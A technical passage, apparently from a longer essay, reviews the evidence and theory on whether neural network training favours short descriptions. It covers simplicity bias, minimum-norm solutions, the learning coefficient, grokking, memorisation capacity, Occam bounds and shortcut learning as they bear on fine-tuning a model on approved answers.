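Even when a principle gives the shortest description of the approved answers, it affects the model only if training finds it. The ordinary training loss has no term for the length of the model's description, so if gradient descent finds functions with short descriptions more often, something other than the loss must be the cause.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why gradient descent might prefer short descriptions. More settings of the weights might produce simple functions than complex ones. Gradient descent might end at small weights, or in regions where the weights need little precision. It might also learn common patterns before individual cases. More than one of these could be true, but they concern different quantities, and none of them establishes a preference for short descriptions without further argument.

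### Most settings of the weights give simple functions

A network with random, untrained weights still computes some function. If the weights are drawn at random many times, a function that many weight settings produce will turn up often. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that these frequent functions are the simple ones.

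Random programs show why a preference for short descriptions is plausible. Suppose a computer receives 100 random bits and stops reading as soon as it has a complete program. If a function has a 10-bit program, the other 90 bits can be anything, so at least one string in 2^10 computes it. A function that needs all 100 bits may come up only once in 2^100 strings. Each extra bit of description roughly halves a function's probability.

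A network's weights are not a program, but Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that a similar bound applies to them:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The bound rules out high probabilities for very complex functions. It does not prove that simple functions have high probabilities, so researchers had to measure those.

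Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven inputs can combine in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the counts followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function appearing in about one setting out of 89r. If the law holds for all the functions, the most likely one is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least likely, although sampling could confirm only the top of that range.

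To measure complexity, they wrote out each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure counts the new substrings that appear as the string is read from left to right, and file compression software uses the same idea. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, so the result does not depend on this one measure.

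A bias towards simple functions has to be strong enough to make up for how few of them there are, since about 2^K functions have complexity K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, point out that if each function's probability falls as 2^−K, the bias cancels the growth in the number of functions, and random weights give all levels of complexity about equally often. A slightly weaker bias is much less useful. If probability fell as 2^−0.9K, functions of complexity 100 would come up 2^8 = 256 times as often, in total, as functions of complexity 20.

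Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the simplicity bias. They used networks with the tanh activation function (the formula each unit applies to its total input), in which larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. Networks with small starting weights did far better than this on simple targets. Networks with starting weights eight times as large did much worse. For them, too, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex functions. When the target was complex, both kinds of network did badly.

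In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. The unbiased learner made more errors each time they raised this limit. Raising it beyond the target's own complexity made little difference to the strongly biased network, because that network rarely arrives at more complex functions even when they are allowed.

These calculations concern random weights, but networks are trained by gradient descent. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect the two by assuming that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with no training errors. Mingard and colleagues tested a consequence of this assumption. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that functions of that complexity would fit the training data. The product predicted the main features of the distribution of complexities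 across 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training-set sizes.

This is good evidence that trained networks favour simple functions, at least for small networks on small problems. In this experiment, the preference came mostly from the network's design and starting weights rather than from gradient descent, which behaved roughly like a random search among the solutions that fit the training data.

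A different network design can weaken the simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues found that enlarging the starting weights changed the bias a great deal in networks that use the tanh activation function, but barely changed it in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Tanh networks that were deeper or had larger starting weights also made more errors on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Standard designs seem to have the useful bias, but we can't assume that every network does. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training algorithm adds to this one.

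### Small weights and small changes

For linear models, researchers can prove which solution gradient descent will find. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two inputs and one training case, in which the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this case exactly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5), because any pair with w1 + 2w2 = 5 does. Each update changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so w2 always changes twice as much as w1. If the weights start at (0, 0), they move along a straight line and stop at (1, 2).

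Of all the exact solutions, (1, 2) has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). With more training cases, the smallest-norm solution is still the only exact solution that gradient descent can reach from zero, because each update is a combination of the training inputs. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used this result in 2017 to argue that gradient descent has a built-in preference among solutions, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts.

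A solution with a smaller norm can have a longer description, though. The solution (0, 2.5) ignores the first input, so it takes only one number to state. But its norm is 2.5, compared with 2.24 for (1, 2), and gradient descent arrives at (1, 2), which uses both inputs.

The result also depends on where training starts. From (3, 0), the same updates lead to (3.4, 0.8), the exact solution closest to the starting point. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the corresponding solution would be the one that changes that model least, rather than the one with the smallest weights. This would fit the compression explanation if a model that already represents a principle needed only a small change to start applying it. But the proof covers linear models and is only an analogy for networks with many layers.

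Developers can also build a preference for small weights into training through weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If sender and receiver agree on a code based on a normal distribution centred on zero, the number of bits needed for each weight grows with its square. Under that particular code, training with weight decay therefore minimises a quantity that includes something like L(M).

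But weight decay cannot be the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues trained image networks without weight decay and two similar techniques, and the networks still did very well on new images, only slightly worse than with them.

### Solutions that need little precision

The third candidate comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to extend Bayesian statistics to models such as neural networks. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which took the place of the parameter count in the two-part codes described earlier. If V(ε) is the volume of the weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε

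V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

apart from a factor that changes more slowly.

Suppose a model has two weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. The region within ε of the best loss is then an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If only one of the weights affects the predictions, the region is a strip with a width proportional to the square root of ε, so λ = 1/2. A model with d weights has λ = d/2 if its loss rises quadratically in every direction. Neural networks have a lower value because their solutions are degenerate, meaning that many changes to the weights, alone or in combination, make no difference.

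The number of nats needed to pick out a region of volume V is −ln V, so stating the solution to within ε takes about λ ln(1/ε) nats. With n training examples, an error of 1/n in the loss per example adds only about one nat in total, so greater precision than that is not worth sending. Setting ε = 1/n gives a total cost of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that, when the model can represent the true distribution, there is a two-part code whose excess over the ideal length grows as λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of data points.

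If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ has the shorter description. Suppose one has λ = 10, the other has λ = 60, and there are 10,000 examples. The simpler solution's description is then 50 × ln 10,000 ≈ 460 nats shorter. A Bayesian learner, which assigns probability to all weight settings according to how well they fit, would place about e^460 times as much probability on the region around the simpler solution. With enough data, a lower loss can outweigh the difference in λ. If the more complex solution's loss were lower by 0.02 nats per example, this would happen at about 25,000 examples.

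Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights and is not a Bayesian learner. The main evidence that λ matters in large networks comes from Pythia, a family of openly available language models with saved copies from many stages of training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports an experiment on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The experimenters rounded each model's weights to an ever coarser grid until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of grid values the model needed with an estimate of its λ. Over much of training, the two were almost perfectly linearly related (R² = 0.98).

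This shows that λ tracks how compressible a real language model is, but not that training selects for a small λ. Both λ and the required precision rose during training, as expected for models that were learning more about their data. Testing for a preference would require comparing different solutions with the same loss. Estimates of λ also depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, and nobody knows the true λ of a large language model.

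### Common patterns before individual cases

The order in which a network learns things could also produce a preference for short descriptions. Of the 1,000 bank requests, 950 follow the rule about account holders and 50 are exceptions. Early in training, each request pushes the weights a little in the direction that would improve the model's answer to it. The 950 push towards following the rule and the 50 push against it, which leaves a net push of 900. Only one request pushes towards a change that helps only with a particular daughter's power of attorney. If the pushes are of similar size, the network will learn the rule long before it learns the exception.

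Devansh Arpit and colleagues observed this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). When some of the training labels were wrong, networks first got better at classifying new cases, then got worse as they memorised the wrong labels. A developer who stopped training before the decline would have a network that had learned the pattern and few of the errors.

This effect could be important in fine-tuning, which often involves only a few passes over the data. But it only influences what the model learns first, and the advantage can disappear with more training. It also favours whatever covers the most examples and is easiest to learn, which may be a simple rule rather than the principle that also explains the exceptions.

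### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues' best-known experiment seems to count against the idea that networks prefer short descriptions, because it showed that they readily learn labels that have no short description. They replaced the labels of a standard set of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks reproduced the random labels almost perfectly, and Valle Pérez and colleagues note that training took not much longer than on the correct labels.

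Networks that memorise random labels could still prefer the short description when one exists, since even a learner that followed MDL exactly would have to store random labels as a list. The random-label experiment does rule out the explanation that networks generalise because they can represent only simple functions. The networks in the experiments on Boolean functions could also express almost any function, but they mostly arrived at simple ones when simple ones fitted.

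The bias is thus a tendency towards simple functions, not a limit on what the network can learn. The classical theorems that guarantee good results on new cases rely on such a limit, so they don't apply here. Whether a tendency can provide the same guarantee is a separate question, discussed under the third premise.

### From memorised sums to a general method

A network can sometimes replace memorised answers with a general solution long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this in 2021 and called it grokking. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on some of them. It soon gets all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. For a long time nothing seems to change, and then its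 accuracy on the other pairs also climbs to 100%.

Listing each answer takes log2 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so listing 3,000 answers takes about 20,000 bits, while the rule for addition modulo 113 takes the same few bits for any number of pairs. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that trained networks implement this rule by representing numbers as angles and adding them with trigonometry, so that sums wrap around at 113. This mechanism develops gradually and keeps developing well after the network has memorised the training pairs.

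*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that weight decay is why training keeps changing a network that already makes no errors on its training data. Varma and colleagues suppose that the network contains two circuits, or parts that compute answers in different ways. One has memorised the training pairs and the other carries out the general method. Both raise the score of the right answer. Higher scores lower the prediction loss by making the network more confident, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it reaches the same scores with a smaller weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

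The general circuit must also be slower to learn, or there would be no delay before the model generalises. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two lookup tables in place of the circuits and removed one condition at a time. The simulation never generalised when the general table was less efficient than the memorising one, and it generalised from the start when the two were equally quick to learn.

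The account predicts that the amount of data matters, because the general circuit works equally well for any number of training pairs, while the memorising circuit has more to store with every pair. Varma and colleagues tested this on networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, and on networks that had almost entirely adopted the general method. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score, and the others didn't. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient and above which the general method is. This crossover is like the one between a list and a principle, but measured in norm instead of bits.

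It follows that a network should be able to lose the general method. Varma and colleagues took networks that answered every pair correctly and continued training them on a small subset of those pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the account predicts, and a similar collapse occurred on other tasks. The networks already answered every pair in the subset correctly, so it contained no new or conflicting information, and the collapse is hard to explain without some preference for the more efficient of two solutions.

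They also looked for cases near the critical size, where neither circuit should dominate. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended up answering only some of the unseen pairs correctly. In one example, accuracy on those pairs settled at 83%.

These results are the clearest demonstration that training can favour a general solution over a memorised one when both fit the data, but the conditions are unusual. The networks had a single layer, and the explanation relies on weight decay, although grokking also occurs without it, more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect, such as the built-in biases of gradient descent, also favours the general solution. They also point out that modular addition seems to have no solutions between memorising and the general method. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, through many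 circuits that differ in speed and efficiency, so it need not change suddenly.

In modular addition, the network also memorises first and finds the pattern later, the reverse of the order Arpit and colleagues observed. This suggests that a network can be slow to find a solution even when that solution is efficient. Varma and colleagues do not know why general circuits take longer to develop. This is a practical difficulty for the compression explanation, because a short fine-tuning run might end before the network reaches the principle, even if the principle would have been the most efficient solution.

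### When longer training brings memorisation

Longer training can also have the opposite effect. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) examines small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, trained on a fixed collection of tasks. Given a new prompt, a model can either work out the task from the examples, even if it was not among the training tasks, or treat the prompt as an instance of a task it has memorised. For a given number of training tasks, models that trained for long enough moved from working out the task towards relying on memorised ones.

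This is consistent with training preferring short descriptions, because memorisation can make the total description shorter here. A list of the training tasks has a fixed length, and it slightly improves the model's predictions on every further training sequence, because those sequences all come from the listed tasks. The bank's list of fifty accounts with standing instructions was shorter than a principle for the same reason. In modular addition, the memorised answers are no more accurate than the general method, so better predictions don't offset their length.

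Weight decay also seems to matter for in-context learning. Varma and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning faded over long training without weight decay but remained strong with it. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency also explains this result, because the circuits behind in-context learning are general.

A model can learn a general method and later stop using it, even if its loss improves throughout. Developers who want a model to keep a principle need to keep training it on new kinds of cases, not only on more examples of the old kinds.

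### How much a language model can memorise

Limited storage capacity could also force a model to generalise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the number of bits its predictions save when used to encode the sequences.

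The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger ones, the total they memorised levelled off at around 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra storage went unused. A better training method might store more per weight. The figures also depend on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same approach to random labels and a different family of transformers, and reports about 0.78 bits per weight.

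Morris and colleagues then trained models on varying amounts of real text from the web. With small datasets, the models memorised passages. As the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse. Once the information exceeded that capacity, predictions improved rapidly and the models retained less about particular passages. With the largest datasets, the models could complete passages from their training data hardly more often than unseen ones, so their correct completions of training passages came from general knowledge of the language.

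One theory from Morris and colleagues is that a full model has to share information between examples because it can no longer store each one separately. If so, limited capacity favours short descriptions even though the loss has no term that rewards them. Once a model has used all its capacity, it can reduce its errors further only by finding shorter descriptions. The timing fits this theory, but they did not test it against others.

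The argument applies much better to pretraining than to fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000 of that text. Even if the text were first compressed tenfold, the model could memorise only about one part in 200.

Suppose a developer then fine-tunes this model on 5,000 approved answers of 500 tokens each. Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits to specify, so the whole set contains at most 42.5 million bits, or 0.15% of the model's capacity. Even if pretraining has already filled the model, memorising the answers would overwrite only a tiny part of what it stores. If the model learns a principle from the answers, it is unlikely to be because it lacked the space to memorise them.

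### From simplicity to description length

Several things can break the tie between functions that fit equally well, and they usually favour something simple, but there is more than one kind of simplicity. In the linear model with two inputs, the solution with the smallest norm can differ from the one that uses the fewest inputs. The gap is larger for the moral theory on which an action is right when an odd number of twenty facts hold. That theory is short to state, but by measures of complexity based on how sensitive a function is to its inputs, which Valle Pérez and colleagues also found to correlate with probability, it is as complex as a function can be. Such functions are a standard example of something gradient descent struggles to learn, so a principle can be short in English and still be out of reach for a network.

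Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection. Because the length of a description depends on the encoding, they conclude that there is no fact about which individual models are simple until someone chooses an encoding, and that nothing in a learning problem determines that choice.

The network itself could supply a code. If random weights produce a function f with probability P(f), then the correspondence between probabilities and codewords that links prediction to compression gives a code in which f takes −log2 P(f) bits. This answers the objection, but it threatens to make the second premise trivial. Functions that occupy more of the weight space are short in this code by definition, so sampling weights at random will tend to find short ones. The premise is substantial only if the network's code agrees with an independent measure of simplicity. For Boolean functions it mostly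 agrees with Lempel-Ziv complexity and the length of logical formulas, but nobody has an equivalent check for principles about privacy or honesty.

Marty and colleagues have made the most direct test of whether total description length predicts what networks learn. They trained networks on coloured images of digits in which several features predicted the label, and calculated the dataset size at which the shortest description would switch from one feature to another. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes to find where the switch occurred. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would have switched at once.

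The result is impressive, but Marty and colleagues used a prequential code to measure model complexity by how quickly the same sort of network learned each feature by itself. The experiment therefore shows that when features compete, a network relies on the ones it can learn from few examples. It does not show that a person could predict the network's choice by counting the words in two candidate principles. The networks were also trained from scratch, and a pretrained model may find very different features easy to learn.

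Some evidence suggests that short solutions exist, at least for fine-tuning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes a result by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights. They restricted fine-tuning to a small number of directions in the space of weights, and found that 200 adjustable numbers were enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 6,400 bits to send to somebody who already has the pretrained model and knows the directions. However, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 335 million weights, so it may not find a solution this short even when one exists.

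## Whether a short description predicts new cases

Suppose training has produced a rule that fits the approved answers and takes few bits to state. If the next request is of the same kind as the training data, a theorem largely settles whether the rule is likely to be right about it.

A rule that gives the wrong answer to 10% of all requests has a 0.9^100 chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of getting 100 randomly drawn requests right. A learner that considered only this rule would therefore rarely mistake it for a perfect one. But a learner that tries a billion equally bad rules will find, on average, about 27,000 that get a perfect score by luck. Picking one rule out of a billion takes about 30 bits. Allowing more bits lets the learner consider more rules, so it needs more data to rule out luck.

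### The Occam bound

The theorem is often called the Occam bound. Fix a code that gives each rule a codeword, then draw n training cases independently from the source that will also supply the new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the code satisfies

error on new cases − error on training cases ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the length of the rule's codeword in bits. The left-hand side is called the generalisation gap.

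*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof of the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single rule chosen in advance has a gap larger than t is at most e^(−2nt²). If the total allowed chance of misleading training data is δ, a rule with an L-bit codeword is assigned a share of 2^−L δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the rule's limit on the gap. Because the factors 2^−L sum to at most one, the chance that any rule exceeds its own limit is at most δ.

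For a principle of 2,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.26 with 10,000 training cases and 0.08 with 100,000. The table gives the largest possible gap for other lengths, with the same δ:

| Length of the rule | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 bits | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 bits | no guarantee | 0.83 | 0.26 |

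The shortest total description does not always have the best guarantee. In the earlier example, a 100-bit rule had exceptions in one case out of 20, and a 2,000-bit principle in about one out of 180. The principle gave the shorter total description from about 8,000 cases, but it has the better guarantee only from about 210,000, if the guarantee is the training error plus the largest possible gap between that and the error on new cases. The bound allows for the worst case, so the principle may well predict better long before that.

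The cases also have to be independent. If a developer writes fifty requests and then a hundred rewordings of each, the 5,000 results provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent cases would.

### Why the code has to come first

Suppose somebody looks at 10,000 training cases and then invents a code in which the one-bit codeword 0 stands for a table of the answers to those cases, with "yes" for every other case. The formula would limit the gap to less than 0.02, although the table has only memorised the data. That limit is invalid because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a rule chosen in advance. A different training set would have produced a different table, and no single code could give all those tables one-bit codewords.

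Philosophers of science call a version of this puzzle the subfamily problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, replies that the guarantee concerns probabilities before sampling, for a code already chosen. It cannot justify a code made afterwards to fit the result.

By the counting argument given earlier, at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer in a code fixed in advance. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls this scarcity. For example, twenty yes/no facts allow 2^1,048,576 patterns of verdicts, but at most 2^2,000 of those can have descriptions of 2,000 bits or fewer.

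The bound would hold even if a code gave its short codewords to very complicated rules, so a rule with a short description need not be simple in any ordinary sense. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". A good code gives a short codeword to some rule that fits the data.

### Problems on which no learner beats chance

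For most conceivable problems, no such rule exists. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes/no problems, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to twelve of the bank's sixteen requests. There are sixteen possible sets of answers to the other four. If all are equally likely, any prediction for one of those four requests is right half the time, whether it comes from a principle, a memorised list or a coin toss.

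*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar theorem from compression. A classifier that is small compared with the dataset and predicts its labels much better than chance can be used to compress the labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so such a small classifier can almost never do much better than guessing on them, even if it was trained on them.

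This is compatible with the Occam bound, which also holds for random problems. Short rules almost never fit the training data on those problems, so there is no successful short rule for the bound to apply to. The third premise therefore requires assuming that the problems we care about are among the rare ones that short descriptions fit, which the theorem does not establish.

### The explanatory gap

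Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning hide an assumption of this sort behind the word "simplicity".

The classical theorems concern a model class, meaning all the models a learner might return. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its members can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a page can divide three well-placed points in all eight ways, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Enough data will make training error a reliable guide to true error for all the models in a class at once if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The individual models need not be simple. A class of ten very complicated models has a small VC dimension, while the class of sine curves sin(ax), which has only one adjustable number, has an infinite one.

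Modern networks do not meet the conditions of these theorems. They can fit random labels, so their model class is not simple, and they do not give up training accuracy for simplicity. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random. A network that reproduces every training label has zero training error, but even the best possible predictor would disagree with 10% of new labels. The gap between the network's training error and its error on new data therefore cannot fall below 10 percentage points, however much data it has.

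Newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects from the many that fit the data. As the previous section described, that simplicity depends on the choice of encoding. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that they know of no theorem linking it to good prediction, as the classical theorems do for model classes. Without one, "simpler models predict better" is a substantive assumption about which models suit the data, though calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a familiar rule of method.

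They discuss three ways to defend the assumption:

- **The world is simple.** The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of induction, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to credit. Inferring it from the success of machine learning would also be circular if the aim is to explain that success.
- **Our data are simple.** People choose what to record, sort it into categories and put it in standard formats, which may leave simple patterns for a network to find. This is less plausible for text from the internet, which nobody constructed as a dataset.
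- **Simplicity helps in particular domains.** Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have distinctive statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. But Damien Teney and colleagues find that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification and does not suit some other tasks, such as learning from tables. On this view, researchers would have to study each domain separately.

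The second defence seems strongest for fine-tuning data, because developers can write all the approved answers from one short set of principles. The answers would then be simple to describe in the developers' language, but for the defence to work they would also have to be simple in whatever code describes the network's inductive bias.

Sterkenburg defends Occam's razor for learners that deliberately trade accuracy on the training data for simplicity. Fitting a straight line to a few data points from a complicated curve can be sensible, even for someone who knows the curve isn't straight. This defence does not extend to networks that fit their training data perfectly.

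### Compression bounds for real networks

The Occam bound looks like the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing, because L is the description length of an individual model. Wilson argues that the Occam bound and the related PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") already explain how networks with millions of weights can predict well. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a range of weight settings instead of a single one, which saves bits when many settings are equally good.

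To calculate such a bound, researchers train a network, measure its error on the training data, compress its weights into a file, and put the file's size into the formula. The compression method determines the code, and the code must not depend on the training data. A poor match between the code and the network's actual inductive biases weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a compression bound to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs. By the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would need a description shorter than about 4,000 bits to get the same guarantee from 50,000 photographs.

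Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that these bounds are informative and apply to individual models. They reply that a bound is tight only when the models that fit the data also compress well under the chosen code, which is again an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the structure in real datasets.

This reply is right about what the bounds explain, but their guarantee still holds whether or not the world is simple, once somebody has measured the training error and the size of the file. The guarantee does not explain why such a compressible network fits photographs at all. The classical theorems have a similar limitation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge, because a simple model class guarantees a small gap but not that any of its models is good. The classical learner does have the advantage of knowing before training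 that the gap will be small, whereas a developer who relies on compression has to train the network to find out.

### A preference shared by networks and data

Goldblum and colleagues try to support the missing assumption with evidence. They argue that real datasets tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards solutions of low complexity, so networks predict well on many unrelated problems.

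To support the claim about data, the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and several tabular datasets. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels took far fewer bits than a plain list, even counting the network and the decompression code. In another test, they turned each column of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into a pixel, then trained networks designed for photographs on the result. The design of these networks assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is meaningless for table columns. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their performance.

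To test the claim about networks, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but even untrained GPT-2 models produced repetitive binary sequences much more often than irregular ones.

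The sequence experiments are the more convincing part, because the researchers measured simplicity with a code they had defined without reference to the networks. However, this is a modest kind of simplicity, very different from a principle about privacy. The evidence about data comes from datasets people had already collected for prediction, so it cannot establish how common simple problems are in general.

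Wilson also answers the objection that description length depends on the language. Translating from one programming language to another takes a compiler of a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible compared with terabytes of training data. This answer works well for pretraining but poorly for small datasets. Adding even one kilobyte, about 8,000 bits, to a 2,000-bit principle raises the largest possible gap at 10,000 cases from 0.26 to 0.59, which is too loose a limit to be useful for yes/no answers.

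For fine-tuning, the pretrained model can serve as the code. Because it exists before fine-tuning begins, the bound applies as long as the approved answers did not influence pretraining or the choice of model. L then counts only the bits needed to describe the changes fine-tuning makes. Even so, 5,000 independent examples guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 only if those changes take fewer than about 140 bits. The 200 adjustable numbers that were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa take 6,400 bits, which would require about 220,000 examples for the same guarantee. A short principle might still be why a fine-tuned model does well on new requests, but the bound can seldom prove it with a few thousand examples.

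### Regret as a measure of description length

Yang and colleagues looked for a measure that developers could calculate during training. They use one that Blier and Ollivier suggested, which is the length of the prequential code minus the finished network's code length for the same labels. They call this difference the prequential regret.

Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that the expected regret is at least a description length for the trained weights. This length is the number of bits needed to pick out those weights from all the weights the same procedure might have produced, given the same inputs and any plausible labels for them. The theorem requires the network to fit its labels closely without memorising them so thoroughly that the weights reveal almost every label, a condition that Yang and colleagues cannot check directly. The description length can also be very small. It would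 be zero if each photograph had only one possible label and training involved no randomness, because the procedure could then produce only one set of weights.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on test errors from the regret, but as stated it always allows every test answer to be wrong. Their code has to specify which examples were used for training as well as the weights. Four examples can be split into two for training and two for testing in six ways. If the network is wrong about two of the four, there is a 1 in 6 chance that both are in the test set. The limit excludes only outcomes less likely than 1 in 6 multiplied by further factors smaller than one, so it can't exclude this one. The same is true for larger datasets.

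The experimental results are therefore more informative than this limit. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying network depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, measured in either loss or errors. Other researchers had estimated how much information the weights hold about the training data for the same settings, and their estimate had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, the correlations with regret were also above 0.9. Three of those networks, all with a training accuracy below 25%, had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length.

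Among similar networks trained on similar photographs, those with more regret usually have larger gaps between test and training loss. Regret could therefore help a developer compare training runs without a separate test set. The correlation is much weaker evidence that short descriptions cause good predictions, because the prequential code encodes each block of examples before the network trains on it, so regret already includes performance on unseen examples. In these experiments, about half of the examples were encoded by networks that had already trained on at least half of the data. Test loss also measures performance on unseen examples, and both regret and the gap subtract the final training loss, so some of the correlation must come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

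A correlation between runs also doesn't show what causes it. Stronger weight decay, for example, could reduce both the regret and the gap without either affecting the other. A better test would be to compress the trained weights of many networks with equal training loss and check whether the networks with smaller files have smaller gaps. Compressing the weights requires no unseen photographs, so the two measurements would not both depend on them.

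## When the shortest description is a shortcut instead of the intended principle

The Occam bound guarantees nothing about requests that differ in kind from the training data. If a shortcut and the intended principle both answer every training case correctly, but the shortcut takes fewer bits to state, then the shortcut has the better guarantee on familiar cases. A learner that followed MDL would choose it, and the shortcut's failures would appear only on unfamiliar requests.

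A shortcut can be the shorter description even if it sometimes fails in training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is enough unless the bear is a polar bear, while shape is almost always enough. If half the photographs show bears and one bear in ten is white, somebody who knows only the colours still needs an average of about 0.24 bits per photograph to specify the animal. If a rule for recognising shapes takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a rule for recognising colours, colour gives the shorter total description for up to about 20,700 photographs.

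### Networks that use only the simplest feature

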